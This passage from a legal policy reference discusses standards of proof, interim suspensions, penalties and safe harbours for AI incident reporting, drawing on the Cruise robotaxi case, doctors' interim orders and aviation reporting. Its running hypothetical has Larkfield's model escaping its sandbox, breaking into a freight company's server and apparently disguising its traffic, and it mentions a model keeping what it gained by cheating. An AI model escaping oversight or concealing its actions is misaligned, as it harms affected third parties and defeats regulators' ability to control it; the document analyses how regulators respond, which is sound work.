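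The choice depends largely on how many invalid claims would succeed because of the presumptions. Suppose 100 people sue developers and 40 have valid claims, but only 15 of those can prove them unaided. Courts then make 25 mistakes, all against claimants. If the presumptions help 20 of those 25 claimants win but also let 10 of the 60 invalid claims succeed, courts make 15 mistakes. If 30 invalid claims succeed instead, courts make 35. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI, but the example shows why logs matter so much, since developers with reliable logs can defeat most invalid claims. A rule that presumes a defect when developers withhold those logs is also easy to defend.

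The presumption based on complexity is more controversial because it can apply even after a developer has handed over everything it has. A fully cooperative developer may be unable to explain why its model deleted a file. The argument for making the developer pay is that it chose to sell a system it could not explain and the user had no way to investigate, but a claimant could then win without anyone knowing what happened. The claimant must first show that a defect or causation is likely, which limits that risk, but courts will have to decide how much evidence is enough to show this.

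The United States has not made a similar change at federal level. California's SB 53 lost liability provisions before it became law, according to *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). The EU also stopped short of general reform. In 2025 the Commission abandoned a separate AI Liability Directive that would have eased the burden of proof in negligence cases. A European freight company would therefore have to use its own country's ordinary law, and in many countries it would have no general right to search Larkfield's records for evidence.

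## Whether one institution may use two standards

On the invented figures used earlier, a confession with a 17 per cent chance of being true was enough to suspend Larkfield's model for two weeks but not to fine the company. Larkfield could call this inconsistent and argue that the regulator should do both if it believes the confession and neither if it doubts it.

A regulator can keep to one probability estimate and still make different decisions, just as someone who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of rain can sensibly pack an umbrella without cancelling the picnic. The complaint would be fair if the regulator put the probability at 17 per cent when it suspended the model and at 80 per cent when it imposed a fine, with no new evidence in between.

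### The argument and its premises

The argument for two standards is this:

1. A restriction depends on what a system might do next, and a sanction depends on whether its developer broke a rule.
2. Mistakes about restrictions and mistakes about sanctions do different amounts of harm.
3. The regulator can lift a restriction that turns out to be needless.
4. The same disclosure may therefore justify a restriction without justifying a sanction.

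Larkfield's letter proves that the escape happened but not that a rule was broken, so even under a single standard it could justify a restriction but not a sanction.

However, regulators sometimes impose restrictions for reasons other than future danger. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, can seek an interim order, which temporarily restricts a doctor before the facts are finally decided. Under the GMC's *Decisions on interim orders (Doctors)*, a doctor who poses no immediate risk to patients may still need an order if letting them practise could seriously damage public confidence. A criminal charge unrelated to medicine can be enough. To the doctor, this must feel much like a punishment. If a regulator suspended Larkfield's model mainly because the escape had angered the public, the suspension would not be preventing harm, so the argument for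 a low standard would not support it.

Weighing the harm from each kind of error usually supports a lower standard for restriction, but not always. In 2021 a British doctor, Samuel White, challenged an interim order that stopped him from giving his views on the Covid-19 pandemic on social media. The High Court held that the tribunal had overlooked a special rule on restraining speech before a trial. 2 Hare Court (2022), a London barristers' chambers, explains that courts should be very slow to make such an order unless the applicant is more likely than not to succeed. Interim orders that only restrict a doctor's medical work require much less. Courts treat a mistaken ban on speech as especially harmful, so the same tribunal has to use different standards for different restrictions.

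A fine is easier to reverse than a suspension, so the premise about reversibility needs changing. The regulator can repay a fine with interest, but it can't give Larkfield back its lost weeks or customers. The better reason for a low standard is that restrictions are often urgent. US federal agencies generally have five years to seek a civil penalty, so a regulator loses little by collecting more evidence before it fines Larkfield. If it waits that long to suspend a dangerous model, the harm may already have happened.

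With that change, the argument works for restrictions that are urgent, aimed at future harm and no longer than the regulator needs to investigate.

### Two standards in existing law

Several legal systems already use one test for a temporary order and another for the final decision.

| Setting | Test for the temporary order | Test for the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| UK doctors | The order is necessary to protect the public, or is otherwise in the public interest or the doctor's own interests | The GMC proves the facts on the balance of probabilities, and the tribunal judges whether the doctor is fit to practise |
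| US pilots | Safety requires the order to take effect immediately, assuming the allegations are true | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proves its allegations on the balance of probabilities |
| US civil lawsuits | The applicant is likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm, and the balance of hardships and the public interest favour an order | The claimant usually proves the case on the balance of probabilities |

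An interim orders tribunal can suspend a doctor, or impose conditions on the doctor's work, for up to 18 months. It makes no findings of fact, but it assesses the strength of the information, and the concern must be credible. The GMC warns its staff that a referral may be premature if the only evidence is hearsay or speculation, but adds that a lack of corroboration early in an investigation should not, by itself, prevent a referral. HCPTS, the tribunal service for paramedics, physiotherapists and some other professions, goes further and tells panels that they need not decide whether there is a case to answer.

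The High Court's *Sheela Jogula Ramaswamy v General Medical Council* (2023) collects judges' differing descriptions of the threshold for doctors. One judge looked for a prima facie case, meaning evidence that would prove the allegation if nobody contradicted it. Another denied that this was the threshold. A third held that any risk is enough unless it is "wholly fanciful".

That last test is extremely easy to meet, but the tribunal must also balance the risk against the doctor's interests, which limits what it can do on weak evidence. Dr Ramaswamy's order allowed her to practise but required her to tell the GMC and her employers certain things, get approval for work outside the National Health Service and avoid temporary posts shorter than four weeks.

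In the United States, a pilot who appeals the loss of a licence can ordinarily keep flying until the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) decides the case. If the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) declares an emergency, the pilot must stop flying immediately. The pilot then has two days to challenge the declaration, according to the NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals*. Under the regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, a judge decides the challenge within five days, without a hearing, and assumes that the FAA's factual allegations are true.

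In its 2003 rule, *Practice and procedures*, the NTSB considered requiring a preponderance of the evidence at this stage and refused. It reasoned that an emergency determination does not easily lend itself to proof, and that pilots can contest the facts in the full appeal, which must finish within 60 days. This reasoning is only partly sound. Evidence can show whether a mechanic falsified inspection records, while deciding whether the aircraft can safely fly for another two months takes judgement. But that judgement depends on whether the mechanic falsified the records, so a judge who assumes that he did has already accepted most of the FAA's case.

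American civil courts set a higher bar for preliminary injunctions, which are orders that control what a party may do until the trial. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court held that irreparable harm must be likely, not just possible. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), it applied the same test to a federal agency's request for a temporary order. Judges can rely on written statements and hearsay at this stage, so the evidence may be rougher than at trial, but the applicant must still be likely to win.

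Civil procedure therefore gives little support to a 4 per cent threshold. To act on such weak evidence, a regulator needs a statute that lets it issue the order itself, as the DMV had for the Cruise robotaxis.

### The Cruise robotaxi case

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car braked, ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

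Cruise spoke to several regulators the next day. A company representative telephoned an analyst at the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services. The representative did not mention the dragging and, according to the analyst's sworn declaration, said that the car had stopped immediately (California Public Utilities Commission, 2023).

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) met Cruise in person and watched a video. According to the DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video ended when the car first stopped, and officials learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise disputed this and said it had shown the DMV the complete video several times in that meeting, according to The Robot Report.

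On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing, effective immediately. Its two main grounds were that the car's behaviour indicated Cruise's vehicles "may lack the ability" to respond safely when an incident involves a pedestrian, and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by not disclosing the dragging.

The argument about the video affected only the charge of misrepresentation. Nobody disputed that the car had dragged the woman, and a fault in one car's software is likely to exist in the others. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars the next month to update their software, according to Newsday. The DMV could therefore restrict the fleet without first settling what its officials had seen on 3 October. But the regulation required it to determine that the vehicles were "not safe", and "may lack the ability" is a weaker claim. In effect,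 the DMV treated a serious possibility of danger as sufficient.

Misrepresentation looks more like a reason for a penalty. The DMV argued that it was also a safety matter, because the omission made it harder to evaluate the cars. That is reasonable, since a regulator that can't rely on a company's reports has less evidence that its vehicles are safe. But if the DMV had suspended the permits for misrepresentation alone, after receiving the full video, the suspension would have been hard to distinguish from a punishment.

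The penalties took between eight and thirteen months.

| Authority | What it had to establish | Result | Conduct at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMV, October 2023 | The cars were unsafe, or Cruise had misrepresented safety information | Suspension with no end date | The driving and the disclosure |
| Public Utilities Commission, June 2024 | Cruise misled the Commission by leaving out essential facts, whether or not it meant to | $112,500 penalty | The disclosure |
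| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), September 2024 | Cruise's written reports left out required details of the crash | $1.5 million penalty | The disclosure |
| Justice Department, November 2024 | Cruise gave NHTSA a false record, intending to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation | $500,000 fine and a three-year agreement | The disclosure |

None of the three penalties was for the collision. Cruise compensated the injured woman through a settlement that SFist (2024) puts at $8 million, nearly four times the three penalties combined.

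The Commission charged Cruise $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days that Cruise had not given it a full account. Cruise had offered $75,000, and a judge told the company to explain why it should not pay more. Claims Journal (2024) reports that $112,500 was the maximum the Commission could impose. That was the limit under the provision the Commission used, but the California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) had also cited a provision that allows up to $100,000 per offence, with each day counted separately.

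The reporting violations were narrow enough that NHTSA could penalise Cruise without deciding whether its cars were safe. Cruise had sent the agency the complete video on 3 October, before it filed its first written report. But the rules required a written description of what happened before, during and after the crash, and Cruise left the dragging out of that report and another report eight days later. NHTSA's *Consent Order* presents the violations as the agency's assertions and leaves open a separate investigation of the driving system.

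The Justice Department had to prove intent, which would have been the hardest element to establish at trial. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California), employees tried to show NHTSA the video on a call that morning, but technical difficulties kept the part with the dragging from playing, and the employees did not describe it aloud. A jury might have blamed the connection for the omission on the call, but that would not have explained why the written reports also left the dragging out. Cruise admitted the charge and agreed to pay, so no jury had to decide whether it had intended to mislead.

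### When a suspension costs more than a fine

Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide after the DMV's order. NBC Bay Area's *CPUC orders Cruise to pay $112,500 in penalties* reported that when the Commission imposed its penalty eight months later, Cruise's permit to carry passengers was still suspended with no date for its return. General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024, citing the time and money the business would need and growing competition. The suspension was therefore not the only cause, but it almost certainly cost Cruise more than the $2.1 million it paid in penalties.

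A doctor might similarly be suspended for longer over an allegation than over a proven offence. An interim suspension can last 18 months, while a suspension at the end of a case can initially last no more than 12.

A mistaken suspension does more harm the longer it lasts. A low standard of proof can therefore justify the first weeks of a suspension but not the eighth month, even if the suspension is only a precaution.

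Legislators could build this into the law by making every order expire and requiring a fresh finding, on stronger evidence, for each renewal. A credible report might be enough to suspend Larkfield's model for two weeks. The regulator might then need reasonable grounds to extend the suspension for three months, and proof on the balance of probabilities after that. At the last stage, it should have to prove that there is a serious risk, not that harm will follow.

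### Carrying an interim finding into a later case

A developer may also worry that a regulator will suspend its model on weak evidence and then use the suspension as proof in a case for a fine. The Commission came close to this with Cruise. In its December 2023 order, it took official notice of the DMV's suspension order and the facts in it, accepting them without separate proof. The Commission then reasoned that because the DMV had determined that Cruise broke the DMV's reporting rules, Cruise had also broken the Commission's. The DMV had made that determination in three weeks, without a hearing, and Cruise disputed it.

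The Commission had other evidence, including its own analyst's account of the telephone call, and it offered Cruise a hearing. Cruise proposed a settlement instead. The shortcut probably made no difference to the result, but it could if a developer had a good defence.

The American doctrine of issue preclusion partly deals with this problem. A court treats a question as settled if an earlier court has decided it in a final judgment between the same parties. A temporary order is usually not a final judgment, so the doctrine seldom applies to one. Even when it might, *§ 28 Exceptions to the General Rule of Issue Preclusion* in the American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Judgments lists exceptions. A later court can decide the question again if the first proceeding used much less thorough procedures, if the losing party could not obtain review, or if the burden of proof has changed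 significantly.

The Restatement gives the example of two drivers who collide. The first driver sues under a law that makes him prove he was not careless, and he loses because he can't prove it. The second driver then sues him, and now has to prove that the first driver was careless. The earlier verdict does not establish this, because the evidence may have been evenly balanced.

For the same reason, an order suspending Larkfield's model on a 17 per cent probability could not settle whether the model disguised its traffic. The facts would still have to be proved before a fine was imposed. A finding made under a higher standard can bind a later case that uses a lower one, so a developer convicted beyond reasonable doubt usually can't deny the same facts in a lawsuit over damages.

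*University of Texas v. Camenisch* (1981) shows how the separation works. A deaf graduate student won a preliminary injunction that made his university pay for a sign-language interpreter. He had graduated by the time the case reached the Supreme Court, but the parties still disagreed about who should pay for the interpreter. The Court held that the injunction had not settled this, because the student had only had to show that he was likely to win, and sent the question back for trial.

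Even if the first decision does not bind the second, officials may still want to justify what they have already done. If the person who suspended Larkfield's model also decides whether to fine the company, a decision not to fine may look like an admission that the suspension was a mistake. The US Constitution usually permits this arrangement. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed a state medical board to investigate a doctor and then judge the charges itself. Legislators would therefore have to require separate decision-makers. Britain has gone some way towards this for doctors. The GMC investigates them, and a separately run tribunal service hears the cases.

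The regulator should also word its first order carefully. An order that "determines" that a developer misrepresented the facts is easy to quote against the regulator later. The regulator could write instead that it has credible information that the model left its sandbox, that it has not decided whether Larkfield broke any rule, and that the suspension rests only on the risk of another escape.

### Arbitrary and political use

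Officials who need little evidence to halt a company's product can do so for bad reasons, such as punishing a critic or helping a competitor. The experience of American pilots suggests that a right of review may not prevent this. In 2000, Congress gave pilots a quick way to challenge emergency orders. None of the 24 pilots who used it in its first six months won a stay, according to AVweb's *The “Hoover Dam*.

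A judge who has to assume that the allegations are true can't discover that an official invented or exaggerated them, so the figure doesn't show that the FAA was right about all 24, though it might have been. The NTSB reconsidered the assumption in 2012 and kept it. NBAA (2012), a trade group for business aviation, reported that aviation groups had substantially criticised the assumption, but the board said the short timetable made it necessary. The same year, Congress gave pilots the option of seeking review in the federal courts. The NTSB's *Rules of Practice in Air Safety Proceedings* describes the courts' review of emergency orders as "substantive independent and expedited".

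Assuming the allegations are true is much easier to defend when a full hearing will finish within 60 days than when the developer of an AI model might wait a year for a decision on the facts.

British courts give doctors more protection. A judge can consider all the relevant evidence, including evidence the tribunal never saw, and decide how much weight to give the tribunal's view. The tribunal must also explain what risk it identified and why the order is proportionate, though it can do so briefly. In *MXM v General Medical Council* (2022), the High Court overturned an interim suspension, finding that the tribunal had misjudged both the risk and the proportionality of the order. The law firm Blake Morgan notes that the judge also found the tribunal's reasons inadequate.

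Published reasons and prompt review would help with AI models in the same way. Outsiders could check whether the restriction fit the stated danger and whether officials had treated a rival's model differently after a similar incident. They could do neither with the export-control directive of June 2026, because the government did not publish detailed evidence for it. Where the evidence really is secret, a judge with security clearance could review it within days.

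The standard of proof should stay low in a true emergency, because raising it would also block justified orders. A review can catch an official who acted in bad faith without requiring an honest one to prove a danger that is still under investigation.

### Temporary orders that become permanent

An official who lifts a suspension will get the blame if the system then does harm, while few people will notice if an unnecessary suspension continues. Officials therefore have a reason to leave temporary orders in place. The DMV's order against Cruise made this easy because it had no expiry date and lasted until Cruise satisfied the department that it had corrected the problems. However, the department let Cruise continue testing with a human safety driver, so the company could still collect evidence.

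A measure with an expiry date ends if nobody acts. Under the FRONTIER Act's time limits, for example, a provisional order would lapse unless the government made the case for a final one. But with an expiry date alone, renewal can still become routine. Tribunals reviewed Dr Ramaswamy's conditions twice and kept them both times, and as the 18-month limit approached, the GMC told the court that it would probably need an extension.

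A further obstacle in British law is that only a court can extend an interim order beyond its original term. In a 2022 case, the GMC asked Scotland's Court of Session to extend an order against a doctor. The court refused because the GMC had not applied the test in its own guidance, which was whether public confidence was likely to be seriously damaged if the doctor practised without restrictions (2 Hare Court, 2022).

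A regulator that wanted to keep Larkfield's model suspended could face the same requirement. It would have to show a judge what it had learned since the first order, why the remaining danger still justified the suspension, and why a narrower restriction, such as a ban on connecting the model to the internet, would not be enough. If it had just waited for Larkfield to prove the model safe, it would have little evidence to give the judge.

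## Protecting disclosures from use against the discloser

The freight company had noticed nothing, so Larkfield could probably have repaired its server and kept quiet. Instead it wrote to the regulator. Because the ordinary rules on admissions let an opponent use a company's own words against it, the letter could now support a suspension, a fine and a claim for damages, and that risk may discourage other developers from reporting.

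### When reporting costs less than silence

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell modelled this choice in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). A firm that has broken a rule can report itself and pay a guaranteed sanction, or keep quiet and risk a larger one. It reports if the guaranteed sanction is no more than the larger one multiplied by the chance of getting caught.

Suppose the penalty is $1 million and the authorities catch 20 per cent of the firms that keep quiet. Silence then costs a firm $200,000 on average. No firm will report if it must still pay the full $1 million, but all will if reporting reduces the penalty to just under $200,000. Breaking the rule is no more tempting than before, because it still costs about $200,000. The authorities save the cost of investigating firms that report, and firms that dislike risk benefit from paying a fixed amount instead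 of risking the full penalty.

Charging nothing would also persuade firms to report, but breaking the rule would then cost them nothing, and more of them would break it. (OpenAI's separate reward for model confessions has a similar weakness, because the model keeps what it gained by cheating.)

Kaplow and Shavell considered only sanctions. This reference extends their analysis to a restriction that follows any report. Suppose the restriction would cost the developer $5 million in lost work, and the regulator will impose it whenever it learns of the incident, whoever the source is. A developer that keeps quiet has a 20 per cent chance of bearing both the restriction and a $1 million penalty, for an expected cost of $1.2 million. A developer that reports the incident loses $5 million even if there is no fine, because the restriction is certain.

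A safe harbour is a promise to reduce or waive sanctions for those who disclose on stated conditions. In this example, a safe harbour that removes only the fine does not work, because it reduces the cost of reporting from $6 million to $5 million, which is still more than four times the cost of silence. To make up the difference, the regulator would have to pay the developer $3.8 million to report.

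The regulator could instead increase the penalty for concealment. Let p be the probability that it discovers a concealed incident, R the cost of the restriction, and S the penalty for concealment. If reporting carries no fine, it costs the same as silence when

R = p × (S + R), or S = R × (1 − p) / p

With R at $5 million and p at 20 per cent, S is $20 million. Better detection reduces it quickly:

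| Chance of discovering a concealed incident | Penalty that makes silence as costly as reporting |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | $45 million |
| 20 per cent | $20 million |
| 50 per cent | $5 million |
| 80 per cent | $1.25 million |

If the penalty stayed at $1 million, the maximum per violation under California's SB 53, the regulator would have to discover about 83 per cent of concealed incidents.

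A narrower restriction would also help. Larkfield's letter identifies the faulty server, so the regulator might only need to ban tests on machines with a route to the internet until Larkfield repairs it. If that costs Larkfield $1 million, reporting would cost less than silence, which has an expected cost of $1.2 million. The regulator would have good reason to impose the broader $5 million restriction on a developer it caught hiding an escape, because it couldn't trust that developer's account of what went wrong. The difference in restrictions would reflect how much the regulator knows about the danger, so it wouldn't be a reward for reporting.

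The model leaves out reputation, damages and conscience. It also overstates the cost of reporting for a developer that would have paused its model anyway, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. For that developer, R is only the extra cost of the regulator's restriction. A large penalty for concealing known incidents also gives developers a reason not to look for them, so the law would have to penalise poor monitoring too.

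### Four kinds of protection

Confidentiality limits who can see a disclosure. If the regulator had to keep Larkfield's letter confidential, journalists could not obtain it, but the regulator could still use it to fine the company.

A use limit bars the use of a disclosure for a stated purpose, such as a fine or a damages claim. If the limit covered fines, the regulator could not offer Larkfield's disclosure letter as evidence in a penalty case. But it could learn from the letter that Larkfield kept server logs, demand those logs, and use them to fine the company.

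A derivative-use limit also excludes evidence that the regulator found because of the disclosure. The regulator would need to get the logs through a separate route, such as a complaint from the freight company, and might have to prove that it did so. Proving this can be very difficult. Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, testified to Congress on television under a promise that prosecutors would not use his testimony or anything derived from it. In 1990 a federal appeals court set aside his convictions because the trial judge had not adequately checked whether the testimony had influenced witnesses at his trial.

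Immunity prevents a sanction regardless of the evidence or its source. If Larkfield had immunity from fines, the regulator could not fine it even if the freight company's logs and testimony from three Larkfield engineers proved the violation. That immunity would not stop the freight company from suing.

### Five reporting regimes

Lawmakers have combined these protections in different ways.

| Regime | Protection | Conditions | What remains outside it |
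|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System | The FAA cannot use a report, or information derived from it, in enforcement, and it waives some penalties | For the waiver, an inadvertent violation, a report within 10 days and no violation found in the past five years | Accidents, crimes and violations that show a lack of competence |
| Reports of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | Nobody can use the Board's accident report in a lawsuit for damages arising from the accident | None | The Board's factual reports, and the parties' own records and statements |
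| Device reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | A manufacturer's report is not necessarily an admission that its device caused harm | The manufacturer files the report under the FDA's rules | A court may still admit the report, and the FDA may act on it |
| The US cyber-incident reporting law, CIRCIA | The report cannot serve as evidence, and governments cannot use information obtained solely from it to regulate the reporter | The report complies with the law | Records that already existed, and answers to a subpoena |
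| Article 23 of the EU's NIS2 Directive | The "mere act of notification" does not increase liability | The organisation notifies under the directive | The authorities may use what the notification contains |

The aviation system was a response to an accident in December 1974, when a TWA airliner flew into a ridge near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, and NASA took over collecting the reports the next year because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences.

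NASA removes names and other identifying details from reports before sharing what it learns, except in reports about accidents or crimes, which it passes to the authorities. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record a finding against the pilot, but it waives the fine or suspension for a pilot who meets the conditions.

This system was designed mainly for individuals. The FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program is for companies, so it is closer to Larkfield's situation. The FAA forgoes a civil penalty if an airline reports an inadvertent violation before the agency learns of it, stops the violation immediately and makes a repair that the FAA accepts.

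The rule on NTSB reports keeps the investigators' conclusions out of lawsuits but does not protect anyone's confession. A widow suing an airline cannot show the jury the Board's finding on the probable cause of the crash, but she can use its factual reports and the airline's emails. The Board publishes its conclusions so other airlines can learn from them. If an independent body investigated Larkfield's escape under a similar rule, the freight company would have to prove the cause of the escape without the body's conclusions, but it could use the body's record of what the model did.

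The FDA's rule lets a manufacturer deny having made an admission, but this adds little because a company can normally contradict an informal admission anyway. Congress gave hospitals more protection. A patient cannot use a hospital's report about a device in a private lawsuit unless the hospital knew the report was false.

Of the five, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) offers the strongest protection from lawsuits. Once its implementing rule takes effect, critical infrastructure companies will have to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Courts and regulators cannot receive the report in evidence, or any drafts the company created solely to prepare it, but claimants can still obtain the company's ordinary logs and emails. Regulators can, however, use the reported information if they have agreed to accept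 CIRCIA reports in place of the reports they require themselves.

A company that keeps quiet risks losing this protection. The federal cybersecurity agency can subpoena the information, and if the answers suggest a violation or a crime, it can pass them to a regulator or the Justice Department for use against the company. But CIRCIA concerns organisations that suffer incidents, so after Larkfield's escape it might protect a report from the freight company, if that company is covered, but probably not one from Larkfield.

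The EU's NIS2 Directive requires a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report about a month later. Suppose a hospital reports a ransomware attack and mentions that it had ignored a security update for six months. The authorities cannot treat the hospital more harshly for notifying them, but they can fine it for ignoring the update and use the notification to guide their investigation. German data protection law is more protective, since authorities can use a company's breach notification in proceedings to fine it only if the company consents.

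### Whether protection increases reporting

Denmark changed its aviation law in 2001 to make reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers and to protect them from punishment if they reported within 72 hours. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by the Global Aviation Information Network, records that the Danish air traffic service received 980 reports in the following year, up from 15 the year before. The increase is hard to explain without the new law, but the duty and the protection took effect together, so the figures don't show how much each contributed.

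*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) studied a US Environmental Protection Agency policy that reduces penalties for companies that disclose their own violations. Facilities were more likely to disclose if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed, and if they had recently faced enforcement measures. Both results fit Kaplow and Shavell's model. Protecting disclosers is therefore likely to work best alongside active enforcement.

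Neither study shows how a company behaves when it expects a report to halt its most valuable product. A controller who reports an error can usually return to work, and a factory that reports a missing permit can usually keep operating.

### Separate systems for learning and accountability

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation and healthcare. They classified the systems by seven features, such as who reports, whether reporting is compulsory, and whether the reporter's identity stays secret. They found that a single system seldom serves both safety learning and accountability, because the two goals tend to require opposite designs. For example, if a voluntary system sends reports straight to an agency that issues fines, companies may stop reporting.

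They suggest that policymakers may need a separate system for each goal. One could be a voluntary exchange of safety information like the FAA's, and another could let the public file reports that lead to regulatory audits.

This division is harder to maintain in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots might have made a given mistake, but only a few companies train the most capable models, so a report with the names removed may still reveal which company wrote it. The regulator also needs to know which model escaped to restrict it. NASA's method would therefore suit lessons that developers share with one another, but not urgent reports to a regulator.

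Wei and Heim also recommend collecting reports from many kinds of people. They cite an estimate that the FAA's systems captured 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten other systems contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports and added information to another 7 per cent that others had already filed.

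For AI, additional reports could come from cloud providers, testing contractors, customers and the companies that models break into. These would corroborate what developers disclose and make concealment riskier, so a smaller penalty would deter it.

Developers that share lessons also need some assurance about how recipients will use them. Under an amendment on the House Rules Committee's website (2026), a company that receives information or assistance would lose one legal protection unless it used what it received for an AI security purpose and had reasonable internal controls to limit other uses.

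### GovAI's call for a pilot

In its September 2026 brief, GovAI recommended piloting safe harbours to encourage candid, early reporting. It also recommended compulsory reporting of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, as well as compulsory independent investigations of sufficiently serious events. Developers would have to preserve specified data, and to plan and complete repairs.

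These recommendations support one another. A duty to report near misses would allow penalties for failing to report them, and investigators could use preserved data if the law excluded the report itself. A safe harbour could also depend on the developer completing its repairs.

A pilot makes sense because nobody knows how AI developers would respond to this protection. It could begin with near misses that harmed no outsider, so that the protection would not deprive any victim of evidence. The regulator could compare the speed and completeness of reports with those from before the pilot. It would also need to stage escapes at some developers to see whether they reported them. Otherwise, it could not tell whether an increase in reports came from more candour or more incidents.

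### The White House advice of November 2026

The White House's Super Intelligence Force met on 12 November 2026 and issued advice to federal agencies the next day. Uren (2026), in *Phew! Some Regulatory Relief for AI Hacks*, quotes the task force's view that "prior standards for taking regulatory action in response to cyber incidents may be outdated". It was concerned that strict enforcement could have a "chilling effect on reporting and information sharing", and wanted to encourage good-faith voluntary reports. The leniency would last at least 12 months.

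Press accounts disagree about who would benefit from the advice. Uren describes it as leniency for organisations that fall victim to AI-powered attacks, and Geller gives a similar account. But Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying a Bloomberg report based on an unnamed official, says the aim was to encourage AI companies to report serious security incidents. It presents the advice as softer than the task force's October demand for incident reports.

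The narrower interpretation fits the quoted text better. According to Geller, the statement refers to organisations that "only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place", which describes the targets of attacks. CNA also reports that members discussed national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and, separately, how critical infrastructure providers could come forward "without fear of legal consequences". The task force had planned since October to create a way for AI labs to notify the government of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

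The two interpretations may overlap, because an AI company can also be a victim. Hugging Face would qualify for leniency over the July attack under either interpretation, but OpenAI would qualify only under the broader one. The advice would cover the freight company in the Larkfield case but might not cover Larkfield itself.

Other parts of the advice are unclear. According to Infobae's *El grupo de asesores de IA de Trump busca que bancos* (2026), the government's account of the meeting did not specify which sectors would have to report or whether reporting would be voluntary. The government's account also left open whether the new protection would replace or extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was due to expire in December. None of these accounts mentions a reporting deadline or an exclusion for reckless conduct.

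Uren supports the leniency in the short term because it would be perverse to punish victims for security settings that were adequate a year ago. That argument is much weaker for a developer whose own model carried out the attack. Advice to federal agencies also can't stop a state attorney general or a private claimant from suing. A developer that relied on that advice when reporting an escape would therefore take a considerable risk.

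### What victims would lose

The freight company would object to any rule that kept Larkfield's letter out of court. The company did nothing wrong, and the letter may be its clearest evidence of how the model got in. A derivative-use limit could also stop the company from using the server logs as evidence, if it learned of them only through the letter.

Without some protection, however, there might have been no letter, and the freight company might never have discovered the intrusion. A use limit benefits victims overall if they gain more from learning of extra incidents than they lose in evidence. That is most likely when victims can prove their claims with other evidence. The law should therefore keep logs, emails and witnesses available, as CIRCIA does, and avoid a derivative-use limit in damages cases. It should also require the developer to notify anyone its model has harmed, because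 a company that doesn't know about an intrusion won't know to request the logs.

This compromise does not help every victim. If the engineer who wrote the letter reconstructed the model's route from memory after the relevant logs expired, a court could exclude the only good account of what happened. For serious injuries, legislators might reasonably decide that compensation matters more than encouraging reports, and let claimants use the disclosure.

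### Reckless developers and late reports

A careless developer could also rely on reporting to avoid penalties instead of taking precautions. Suppose Larkfield saves $2 million a year by not isolating its test machines properly, then reports every escape and pays no fines. A careful competitor that spent the $2 million on isolation would be at a disadvantage.

The aviation system limits this by excluding deliberate violations and withholding the waiver from anyone with a recent violation on record. The EPA's policy also lets the agency recover the money a company saved by breaking the rules, so Larkfield would have to give up its $2 million even if it paid no further penalty. Reducing the fine for those who report themselves, as in Kaplow and Shavell's model, would do the same.

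An exclusion for deliberate conduct should depend on what Larkfield's staff knew and did, not on the model's apparent intentions. It should also cover recklessness, for example when staff ignored a written warning about the same server. Developers will be less willing to report if they can't predict whether they will be protected, so the regulator should publish clear examples.

Late reports should lose protection, and slow detection should not extend the deadline. The aviation system counts its 10 days from when the pilot became aware of the violation, or should have become aware of it. Under this rule, a developer that dismissed an obvious alert in June could not count its deadline from July. A short deadline also requires the regulator to accept provisional reports. Good-faith mistakes in a report should not forfeit protection, but deliberate falsehoods should.

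### Keeping the regulator's leverage

Regulators use the threat of a fine to get developers to answer questions and make repairs. If a report removes that threat immediately, the developer has less reason to cooperate afterwards. The regulator can keep some leverage by making protection conditional on preserving the logs, answering questions and completing the repairs, and by withdrawing it if the developer stops cooperating.

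The regulator should also stay free to use facts it obtains independently. If the freight company's logs show that Larkfield's model copied twelve files and returned every night for a month, the regulator should be able to fine Larkfield on that evidence, unless the developer has earned full immunity. The regulator could keep a dated record of what it already knew when the letter arrived, to prevent arguments about where the evidence came from.

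Above all, protecting a developer from fines must not stop a regulator from restricting its system. CIRCIA's limit on the use of reports is broad enough to bar governments from using a report to "regulate" the reporter's activities, and an AI law with the same wording might stop a regulator from suspending a dangerous model based on the developer's own warning. The law should instead list the sanctions that a report can't be used to impose and state that the regulator may use the report to restrict the system.
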